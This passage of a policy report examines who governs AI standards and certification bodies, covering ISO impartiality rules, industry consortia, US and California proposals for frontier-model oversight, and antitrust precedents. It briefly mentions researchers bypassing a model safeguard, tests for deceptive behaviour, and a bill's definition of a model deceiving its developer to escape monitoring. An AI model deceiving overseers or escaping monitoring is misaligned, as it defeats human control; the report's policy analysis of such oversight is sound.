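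ISO sets the impartiality rules for certificates outside the Act. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to consult interested parties and states that the client's fee is a potential threat to impartiality. ISO/IEC 17065, the equivalent for products, bars certifiers from designing or selling the products they certify and from advising the client. It also requires a formal mechanism, often a committee, to give the certifier's management input on impartiality.

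ISO/IEC 17065 goes further than 17021-1. It counts the certifier's own personnel as a single interest, which may not predominate. If management ignores the committee's input, the committee may also act independently, for example by informing the accreditation body or the authorities, as long as it respects confidentiality. It can't overturn a certificate, however. The certifier's clients may sit on the committee, so the rule does not exclude AI developers.

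### Groups that industry founded

Official standards cover procedure in detail but give little guidance on what score a model should reach. Someone has to set those scores before an auditor can test anything, and several industry groups have offered to do it.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, announced the Appia Foundation in June 2026. Appia will write testing criteria and evaluation guidelines that turn international standards into something auditors can check, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Nemko Digital, a branch of a Norwegian testing company, says the founding members include Nemko, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Arm, Armilla AI, Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Naaia, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it helped found Appia partly because societies need institutions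 able to evaluate increasingly capable systems.

The 13 include AI developers, companies that use AI, testers and insurers, and their interests conflict, as described at the start. An insurer that pays for failures, for example, should want demanding tests. But none of the 13 is a consumer group, a union, a university or a public agency. The members write the specifications in working groups open to all members, so anyone who wants to influence the text must join. If regulators or buyers come to rely on Appia's criteria, its members will have decided much of what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open.

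Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members fund and govern it. The Forum publishes reports on safety practices, such as how to test a model for biological risks, and helps members share information about threats, but it does not certify anyone. It is more likely to influence standards by getting developers to agree on a common practice before a standards committee meets. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts from an empty page, so those who already have a policy can frame the discussion.

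AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched it in 2025 with money from venture investors. The company owns the standard and arranges insurance for certified agents, while outside auditors check the client. There are no committee seats to divide, because the company alone decides what the standard contains. The protection against lenient certification is commercial, since insurers will lose money and stop offering cover on good terms if certified agents fail often. This may work for losses that a client can claim, such as a refund that an agent wrongly promised, but it does much less to prevent harm to people who never bought a policy.

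MLCommons began as a consortium for measuring how fast computers run AI models. Its members include chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers and academics. Their fees largely fund it, and people from member companies hold many of its board seats. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a safety benchmark that grades chatbots on their answers to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction.

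AILuminate's middle grades are relative. A system earns "Good" if it gives roughly as many unsafe answers as a reference built from existing open models, and "Very Good" if it gives less than half as many. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit of fewer than one unsafe answer in 1,000. A relative scale is practical when nobody knows what an acceptable rate is, and the standard rises as models improve. But the pass mark then depends on the industry's current performance, which is convenient for the companies whose products meet it. A mixed board might have made the same choice for practical reasons.

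| Group | Who governs it | Who pays | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appia Foundation | Member companies, under the Linux Foundation | Probably member companies, as is usual at the Linux Foundation | Testing criteria for auditors |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI developers, as of 2024 | Its members | Reports and shared practices |
| AIUC-1 | One start-up | Investors and clients | A standard, certificates and insurance |
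| MLCommons | A board with many company members | Mostly member fees | Benchmarks and grades |

Several American bills and laws would create a different kind of private body, with a government agency deciding who may assess AI systems.

### Does membership show in the content?

The earliest systematic comparison covers ethics documents, which are looser than standards. In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021), Daniel Schiff and colleagues scored 112 documents from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019, on how many of 25 ethical topics they covered and in how much depth. Documents from governments and non-governmental organisations covered more topics than those from companies and dealt more with law and regulation, and more people took part in producing them.

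This fits what MSI Integrity found in supply-chain standards, where the missing topics were often those that would cost the large companies most. It is weaker evidence about standards, though. A company's ethics statement describes its own conduct, while a government strategy has to deal with the whole of society, so the government's would probably be broader even if both had the same motives. None of the documents came from a committee where companies and outsiders negotiated the text, and all of them predate ChatGPT and every AI standard discussed here.

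Some people who write AI standards do see industry's influence in them. The expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said that lobbying by technology companies often kept ISO and IEC texts as recommendations, because requirements cost industry money. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that many participants prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. A study that counted topics would miss this difference, which affects how strict a standard is but not which topics it covers.

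The European rewrite of ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest thing to a comparison of two committees working on the same subject. The European committee, JTC 21, had a law to satisfy and officials reading its drafts. SC 42, which wrote the original, had neither, and some of the same people worked on both texts. The rewrite shows that outside pressure can change a text that industry liked, but not what a different mix of members would have written.

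Nobody appears to have measured whether the mix of stakeholders on an AI standards committee changes which risks its standards cover or how strict they are. Simcoe could study delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force because the task force publishes its drafts and its mailing lists, which show where participants work. A researcher who had JTC 21's successive drafts, the comments on each and the commenters' employers could trace which requirements were weakened and at whose request. But CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating bodies, and the Commission says it must refuse public requests for them.

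## Who would control the new bodies proposed for frontier AI?

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put two new Anthropic models under export controls days after their launch. Amazon researchers had bypassed a safeguard on one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide overnight and spent two weeks negotiating their return. By its own account in TechCentral, it had no rules or protocol to follow. The standards committees described so far could not have settled the dispute, because none of them judges whether a particular frontier model is fit for release.

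By the end of September there were at least seven designs for outside checks on frontier developers, some older than the shutdown. Two came from chief executives, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The others came from the White House, Congress, California's legislature and a group of three developers.

| Design | Who picks the people in charge | Industry's share | Who pays | Who oversees it | Do results bind? |
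|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's federal agency (June) | The government | None | Presumably taxpayers | Congress and the courts | Yes, the agency could block a release |
| Draft Great American AI Act (June) | Each private verifier picks its own | Subject to federal conflict rules, not yet written | The developer | A federal testing centre | The centre could refer cases for enforcement |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Not settled | A minority of the board | Mostly the developers | The US government | Not at first, but later a model would have to pass |
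| The administration's FINRA-style plan (July, stalled) | Not public | Not public | Probably industry, as at FINRA | The US government | Not public |
| California's SB 813 (signed in September) | Each private verifier picks its own | No set limit | The developer may | A state agency | No |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (September) | A working group from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not announced | Not announced | No government body | Powers not announced |
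| White House accord (September) | Each developer picks its own auditor | No set limit | The developer | The developer's own board | No |

The plans for a single body on the FINRA model don't specify who would choose its independent members. This matters because, as Harris and Raviv's work on company boards implies, whoever chooses those members may control them.

### A board with an independent majority

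In a plan published on 14 July, Hassabis proposed a standards body like FINRA, the brokers' regulator, backed by the US government and funded by AI developers. It would test the most capable models for cyber and biological dangers and for deceptive behaviour. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

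At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules would cover foreign and open models, but start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, though Elon Musk of xAI called it only a good starting point for discussion.

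On paper, outsiders would control this body, but in practice that depends on who counts as an outsider. For example, a 13-seat board might have seven independent experts and two members each from industry, government and open source. The open-source members could come from Meta or Nvidia, which have released models that anyone can download, so companies might hold four seats. If three of the seven experts also consulted for developers, people with industry ties would hold seven seats, a majority. According to TechCentral, Hassabis left the make-up of the board open.

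Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected to the voluntary stage. He said international standards bodies in finance worked because countries that ignored them faced a real penalty, and that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis expects prestige to be part of the incentive to join, since being tested would mark a developer as one that matters. That might attract a company that expects to pass, but it gives a company that expects to fail no reason to join. FINRA does not rely on prestige, because a firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to be a member.

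Hassabis's plan would also have left in place the power that Lutnick used in June. An administration that disliked a model could still restrict its export after the new body had passed it.

### The government plan stalls

Three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing its own FINRA-style proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, thought such a body could be a reasonable approach if its designers settled some hard questions first. Nguyen had been chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

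They worried about "composition drift", in which a board's public members acquire new conflicts of interest over the years and its priorities shift as a result. FINRA addressed this by having more public governors than industry ones. That looked like a settled feature of the model in July, but in November FINRA asked permission to reverse it.

A body that tests every frontier model before release will learn things that matter to national security and will be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues also warned that if its designers handle this badly, it could become a subsidiary of the intelligence agencies without the protections that apply to those agencies. Security officials could then steer it away from the public's other concerns, such as jobs and privacy, even if industry had no seats.

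The main proposed remedy is to pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested" only with neutral, non-industry funds, while developers pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. This is a better safeguard than a seat quota against companies that fund a body to shape its rules. Companies could still influence the definitions through their technical knowledge, since the people who write them will need to know how the models work.

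The White House plan reached the stage of a draft executive order. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it stalled because too few people in the administration supported it. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the original reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part.

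### Three developers go on alone

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would set it up without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. No launch seems to have been announced by early December.

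The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and decide who is qualified to audit the developers. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself.

The people under discussion for its leadership included Sriram Krishnan, who was a senior White House adviser on AI until June, Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. Nobody had yet approached some of these people. Such candidates can be hard to categorise. Christiano, for example, is a well-known safety researcher who advises the federal testing centre, but he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation,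 which owns part of OpenAI.

Distinguished outsiders could make the authority more independent than its founders' role suggests. But the founders would choose them, and nothing reported so far would stop the founders from replacing them or leaving the authority. FINRA is also private, but it answers to the SEC, and few brokers can avoid joining it. No agency would oversee the authority, and no law would require developers to join. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer precedent, at least until the founders say what penalties the authority could impose.

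The authority's founders would also decide which models count as "frontier". 李 reports that the first round of assessments was expected to leave out Meta and many open-source developers, who could come under the rules later if their models crossed the threshold. Some people in the industry feared that the rules, already in place by then, would create a barrier for competitors who had no part in writing them.

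Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel". In his blog post, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who would write the rules, who could take part and whose interests the rules would serve. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, similarly said that a request for an antitrust exemption to let developers coordinate could look like "moat digging".

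Gomez has a commercial reason to complain, but he could still be right. Peltzman's model predicts that a regulator may favour some producers over others, and a body founded by three producers would be an obvious place for such favouritism.

### Why Meta objects

Zuckerberg's objection is more basic than Gomez's. In September, Amodei called for slower development and common safety standards, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Zuckerberg replied that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

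He is partly right. A company whose chatbot embarrasses its customers will lose them, so it has a reason to prevent this even without a standards body. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, which is probably why Responsible Care did more to reduce accidents than pollution. Companies similarly have less incentive to stop a model from helping a stranger attack a hospital's computers, at least until someone traces the attack.

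Musk proposed instead that competing developers test one another's models before release. This kind of peer review worked better for nuclear utilities, which also had a strong regulator, than for accounting firms.

### A federal agency

Amodei wants the government to hold the authority. In a June essay, he based his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

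Anthropic published a policy framework alongside the essay. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reprints the part on evaluators, which is more specific about independence than most of the rival plans. Under the framework, an evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers could have no major conflicts of interest. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and would publish its own opinion of the report. Anthropic also suggested funding evaluators with government money or a pooled fund, so that none would depend on one developer.

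The agency would have no industry seats, so companies could not hold a majority, but they could still capture it. Stigler's best-known case of capture, the Civil Aeronautics Board, was a federal agency. The FAA has long let employees of aircraft makers do some certification work on its behalf because they know the aircraft best. Congressional investigators criticised that arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency would be under even more pressure to delegate, since so much of the expertise is inside the companies. It would also answer to whoever was president, and Krishnan said while still at the White House that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

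Anthropic is asking for a federal agency while helping to set up a private authority that would operate without one. These positions are compatible if the company sees the authority as a stopgap. But an industry body that seems to be working is a good argument against legislation, so the authority could make a federal agency less likely.

### The testing centre that already exists

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models, and no company has a vote there. According to 李, some members of the authority's working group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models, and wanted to add more tests to its programme.

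However, the centre can examine only what developers agree to show it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that each company grants access at its own discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. The centre also belongs to the department whose secretary restricted Anthropic's models in June. A developer might reasonably fear that what it shows the testers will be used to justify an export order, and a tester might find it hard to contradict a secretary who has already acted.

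Outsiders cannot easily check how the government uses such reviews. In September a coalition asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the public must be able to oversee the government's role in the reviews too.

The draft Great American AI Act, released in June by US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would write the centre into law and give it more duties. The centre would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that audit developers. It would also set the conflict-of-interest rules, read the audits, suspend or revoke licences, and refer cases to the Attorney General. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted material and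 access to staff.

In July the same effort in Congress produced the FRONTIER Act. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception that a test was designed to provoke does not count. The definition matters for control because, under the three developers' plan, their own authority would write the reporting rules. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that several bipartisan proposals for mandatory audits were before Congress in November, but none had become law.

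### Private verifiers that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the idea behind IVOs in 2019, before these bills, under the name "regulatory markets". In their proposal, the government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum rate for a type of accident, and licenses private regulators that can deliver it. Every company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

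This design has no single board, so it avoids the argument about who gets seats on one. It also suits a technology that changes faster than officials can rewrite rules. Its weakness is that the certifiers' customers are the companies they certify. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that private certifiers that compete for business "are incentivized to lower standards to appeal to potential clients".

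Whether a verifier loosens its tests depends on how well the government inspects it. Suppose that a verifier can earn an extra $4 million a year by making its tests one point easier on a ten-point scale, and that losing its licence would cost it $20 million. If inspections are good enough that the easier test raises its chance of losing the licence by 25 percentage points, the expected cost is $5 million and the verifier will stay strict. If weaker inspections raise that chance by only 12.5 points, the expected cost is $2.5 million and the verifier will loosen its test, even if the members of its board stay the same.

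Good inspection of frontier AI is difficult partly because disasters are rare, so a verifier's record is weak evidence of its quality. If a strict verifier's clients together had a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a lenient one's had 2%, the strict verifier would have a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years and the lenient one 82%. A government that judged them on outcomes would usually see no difference. It would have to judge their methods instead, which requires the technical knowledge that the scheme was meant to let it do without.

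There may also be very few verifiers. Fathom, the non-profit organisation that sponsored California's bill, estimated that only a handful of bodies had the expertise to qualify. An agency with three licensed verifiers will hesitate to close one, and the verifiers will know that it is reluctant.

Competition could still raise standards if buyers, insurers or courts could tell strict verifiers from lenient ones and gave more weight to the strict ones' approval. In Chiao, Lerner and Tirole's theory, a tougher standards body could attract clients this way.

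### How California's bill changed

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. The bill originally proposed something close to a regulatory market, but lost parts of that proposal in the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes summaries of the bill's successive versions.

| Version | Who ran the scheme | Main check on industry influence | Effect of a certificate or audit in court |
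|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The state attorney general | Each private body audited its own independence | A defence against injury claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the hearing of April 2025 | The state attorney general | Conflict rules, with reports on directors and donors | A presumption of due care, which evidence could overturn |
| June 2026 | A seven-member commission | Five of the seven seats for people from outside AI companies | No presumption |
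| Signed 9 September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Criteria for independence, and a ban on fees tied to results | Relevant, but not conclusive |

The first version of the bill required the attorney general to consider how independent an applicant was from the AI industry, but set no threshold. Each designated private body would review its own board, funding and links with civil society once a year and report the findings. The attorney general had to designate at least one body and could not alter a body's plan. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to be designated, so it stood to gain from this light supervision.

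TechNet, a trade association, criticised the bill because it feared that industry would be under-represented in the new bodies. Consumer and technology groups objected to the legal shield and to giving government authority to private organisations on such general terms. The bill's academic supporters called it a "third way", in which independent experts would write the standards while remaining accountable to government.

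By January 2026 a state commission had replaced the attorney general, and the June version gave it seven seats. Two went to businesses that develop or deploy AI, one with more than 100 workers and one smaller. The others went to an academic who studies AI safety, a civil society representative, a workers' representative, the president of the state accountancy board or a substitute, and the attorney general or a substitute. Industry therefore had two of the seven votes, and either business could have been a hospital or a bank that only uses AI.

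The governor would have appointed five of the commission's seven members. Encode, an advocacy group, asked that the legislature appoint some of them so that no branch of government had undue influence, and McNerney agreed to give each house's leadership one appointment. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the commission's size, writing that "no seven individuals can reasonably be expected to possess the collective expertise" to judge standards in every industry that uses AI. This is a fair criticism of a small board without staff. Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors harmed companies that were hard for them to understand.

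The commission disappeared in the final amendments, which the Senate approved by 37 votes to none on 30 August.

### What the law says about independence

The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant identifies and manages conflicts of interest, whether the company it assesses controls it, and whether it has any operational or management dependence on that company or its affiliates. An IVO may charge the company reasonable market rates, but neither the fee nor its size may depend on the result.

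The ban on result-based fees is the firmest of these rules. The others are factors for the agency to weigh, and the law does not limit how many people from the AI industry may sit on an IVO's board. It has also changed what independence means, which in 2025 was independence from the AI industry and is now mainly independence from "the party being assessed".

Suppose an IVO with three directors from OpenAI and three from Google assessed an Anthropic model. It would plainly fail the first test but might well satisfy the second. The agency could still reject it under the general clause on conflicts, so the outcome would depend largely on the criteria the agency writes. As with the drug committees, ties to rivals may matter little when an IVO judges a single model, but IVOs also choose their own methods, and the ties matter more in that choice.

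When the commission was dropped, industry lost its two votes but gained a guaranteed advisory role. The agency must set up working groups to help identify standards, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Consumer, labour and civil society organisations, which would have had two seats on the commission, are now among those the agency consults "as appropriate". Requiring engineers from competing companies is sensible because they can expose each other's self-serving claims, but it won't help on questions where the companies agree.

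Each IVO must report annually on changes to its governance and its sources of funding, and the agency's procedures for suspending an IVO must account for conflicts that impair the IVO's independence. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

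SB 813 lacks the compulsory demand that makes a regulatory market work, because it does not require developers to hire an IVO. A company that expects a bad report can go without one, and the main reward for a good report is that a court may consider it. This lowers the stakes of capture for now, since developers do not need an IVO's approval. It also means that IVOs will lose little by being lenient.

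Governor Gavin Newsom wants to go further. On 18 November he released recommendations from a group of experts that included Hadfield. The experts propose that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, and that developers be required to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature agreed, California would have the government targets that Hadfield and Clark had in mind, along with customers required to use verifiers, and the choice of verifier would become very important.

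Illinois has already decided to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor's report must describe how the audit firm manages conflicts of interest and disclose any that its staff have. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Disclosure lets the public see conflicts but does not remove them, though having to sign and publish them may discourage auditors from accepting them.

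### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an assessment by "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent committee of its board to receive the reports. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

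The accord does not define "independent". Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or shared testing method. A company could hire a firm that also sells it consultancy, which ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to do. It could also agree to a fee that depends on the findings, which California forbids for IVOs. The board committee has a similar weakness. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so directors who displeased him could lose their seats.

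This arrangement fits Meta's view best, since each company picks its own checker and no common body judges them all. Zuckerberg praised it as "a significant positive step". Amodei also signed, but said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Trump administration officials distrusted the groups best placed to do the assessments because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down, according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Evaluators who take no money from developers may still have strong opinions about them, and a fair process would have evaluators declare both their funding and their opinions. But if a government disqualified everyone who worries about AI, many of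 the remaining candidates would work for the industry.

Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". So far, a task force has done this work under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversaw FINRA when he chaired the SEC. In early December, the task force and the companies agreed on the first dates. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no fixed date by which to finish, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

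## What does the law allow a body run by industry to do?

No general U.S. federal law sets how many seats industry may hold on a private body that certifies AI, but antitrust law lets a company sue rivals who use a standards body against it. The Constitution also limits what a private body may do once Congress gives it power over people who never agreed to join. The three developers planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face an antitrust suit as soon as they judge a competitor's model. Hassabis's testing body would face the constitutional limits too if the law ever required a model to pass its tests.

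The main antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private plaintiff who wins collects three times its loss. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, almost automatically. They usually judge standards by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

### One officer on a boiler committee

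The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit organisation, writes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by the early 1980s. The code required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

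According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), McDonnell & Miller vice president John James was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay would comply. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who answered it himself. Because he called his reply "unofficial", he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. The reply went out on ASME stationery and in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers about it.

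By the time Hydrolevel complained, James had become chairman of the subcommittee, and he suggested a warning paragraph for ASME's new reply. ASME later investigated and decided that all its officials had acted properly. James's part in the first letter became known only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

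The Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. It held that a standards body is liable when its officers break antitrust law with the body's apparent authority, even if the body gains nothing and never approved what they did. ASME had argued that it should not pay for men who had acted for their own benefit. The Court reasoned that the body is best placed to prevent the abuse, and that excusing it whenever it had not approved the conduct would reward it for not checking what its officers did.

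McDonnell & Miller needed only one well-placed officer and a cooperative chairman, not a majority. Suppose an OpenAI engineer chaired a panel of an AI certification body and sent Cohere's customers an informal opinion that Cohere's safeguards fell short of the standard. Under *Hydrolevel*, the body could owe Cohere damages even if OpenAI held only one seat in ten. A body can protect itself by making officers stand aside when a rival's product is at issue, and by having a second person without industry ties check every interpretation.

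### Packing the vote

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, asked the association to approve its product. An expert panel agreed, which left the decision to a simple majority vote at the annual meeting.

According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the steel conduit industry recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, brought 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 for memberships and travel, and group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, which failed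 by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted no, the other voters favoured plastic by 390 to 164.

The association's board let the result stand because the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them. A jury nevertheless found Allied Tube liable and set the damages at $3.8 million before tripling. Allied Tube argued that it had the same protection as companies that lobby a government, because so many governments adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two. The majority wrote that antitrust law allows competitors to set private standards together only on the understanding that they will do so in a nonpartisan way.

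The jury accepted that Allied Tube acted partly from a sincere belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, and the worry had some scientific basis. So an AI developer that sincerely fears a rival's model still can't rig the vote on it. The recruits cast at most 29% of the votes, less than the one-third share that ANSI's traditional criteria allow one interest on a safety committee. A cap on seats would have stopped them only if it also counted the steel companies' ordinary members.

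### Dentists who sat as a state agency

A state can usually restrict competition without breaking antitrust law, and the boards it creates share some of that immunity. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) clarified the limits of the boards' immunity. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. When shops and salons began whitening teeth, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and the recipients stopped offering the service.

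The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the board was not automatically immune. When "a controlling number" of a board's decision-makers work in the occupation it regulates, the board is immune only if the state actively supervises it. A state official who doesn't compete in the same market must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, and must actually review their substance rather than just be able to.

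This would affect many of the licensing boards that Allensworth counted. Justice Alito asked in dissent whether "a controlling number" of members meant a majority or something less. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff said in guidance later that year that practitioners need not hold a majority, since they could control a board through a veto or by custom. A state AI board might therefore need supervision if developers held four of its nine seats and approving any standard took six votes.

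California's abandoned commission probably would not have needed active state supervision to be immune from antitrust law, because only two of its seven seats were for business. The private verifiers that replaced it can't assume that a state designation makes them immune, whoever sits on their boards.

### What the 2004 statute protects

Congress gave standards bodies some antitrust relief in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work, including interpreting a standard and using it to assess products, by the rule of reason. If the body also notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss from the body.

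The statute protects organisations whose procedures provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. An authority controlled by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would struggle to show a balance of interests. A mix of stakeholders, which is optional for most private bodies, is therefore one of the conditions of this protection.

The protection also covers only the organisation, so companies whose employees take part and that stand to benefit directly from the standard can still face triple damages. If a certifier wrongly failed a small developer's model and the developer lost $50 million in contracts, the certifier might owe $50 million, but the rival companies whose staff had arranged the failure could face a judgment of $150 million. Congress eased the rule in *Hydrolevel* for bodies like ASME but not for companies in McDonnell & Miller's position.

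### The dispute over a waiver

The September call for a slowdown went beyond common safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggested that developers in democratic countries also agree on limits to the speed of AI progress. He conceded that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes his request that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

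Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded three days later that companies asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time set off all his alarm bells, because they were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and had not named Anthropic. His fear combines two worries that Stigler's readers usually treat separately, since regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption would let incumbents cooperate.

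OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic about the need for permission. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered any laboratory a meeting and said none had asked for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by early October AI companies had asked both Congress and the regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

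Lehane and Amodei can both be right, because they were describing different activities. Federal agencies said in 2014 that companies may generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* expects similar treatment for reports of incidents and model vulnerabilities. An agreement about how fast to build is legally much riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output, which is automatically illegal, and would probably not accept safety as a justification.

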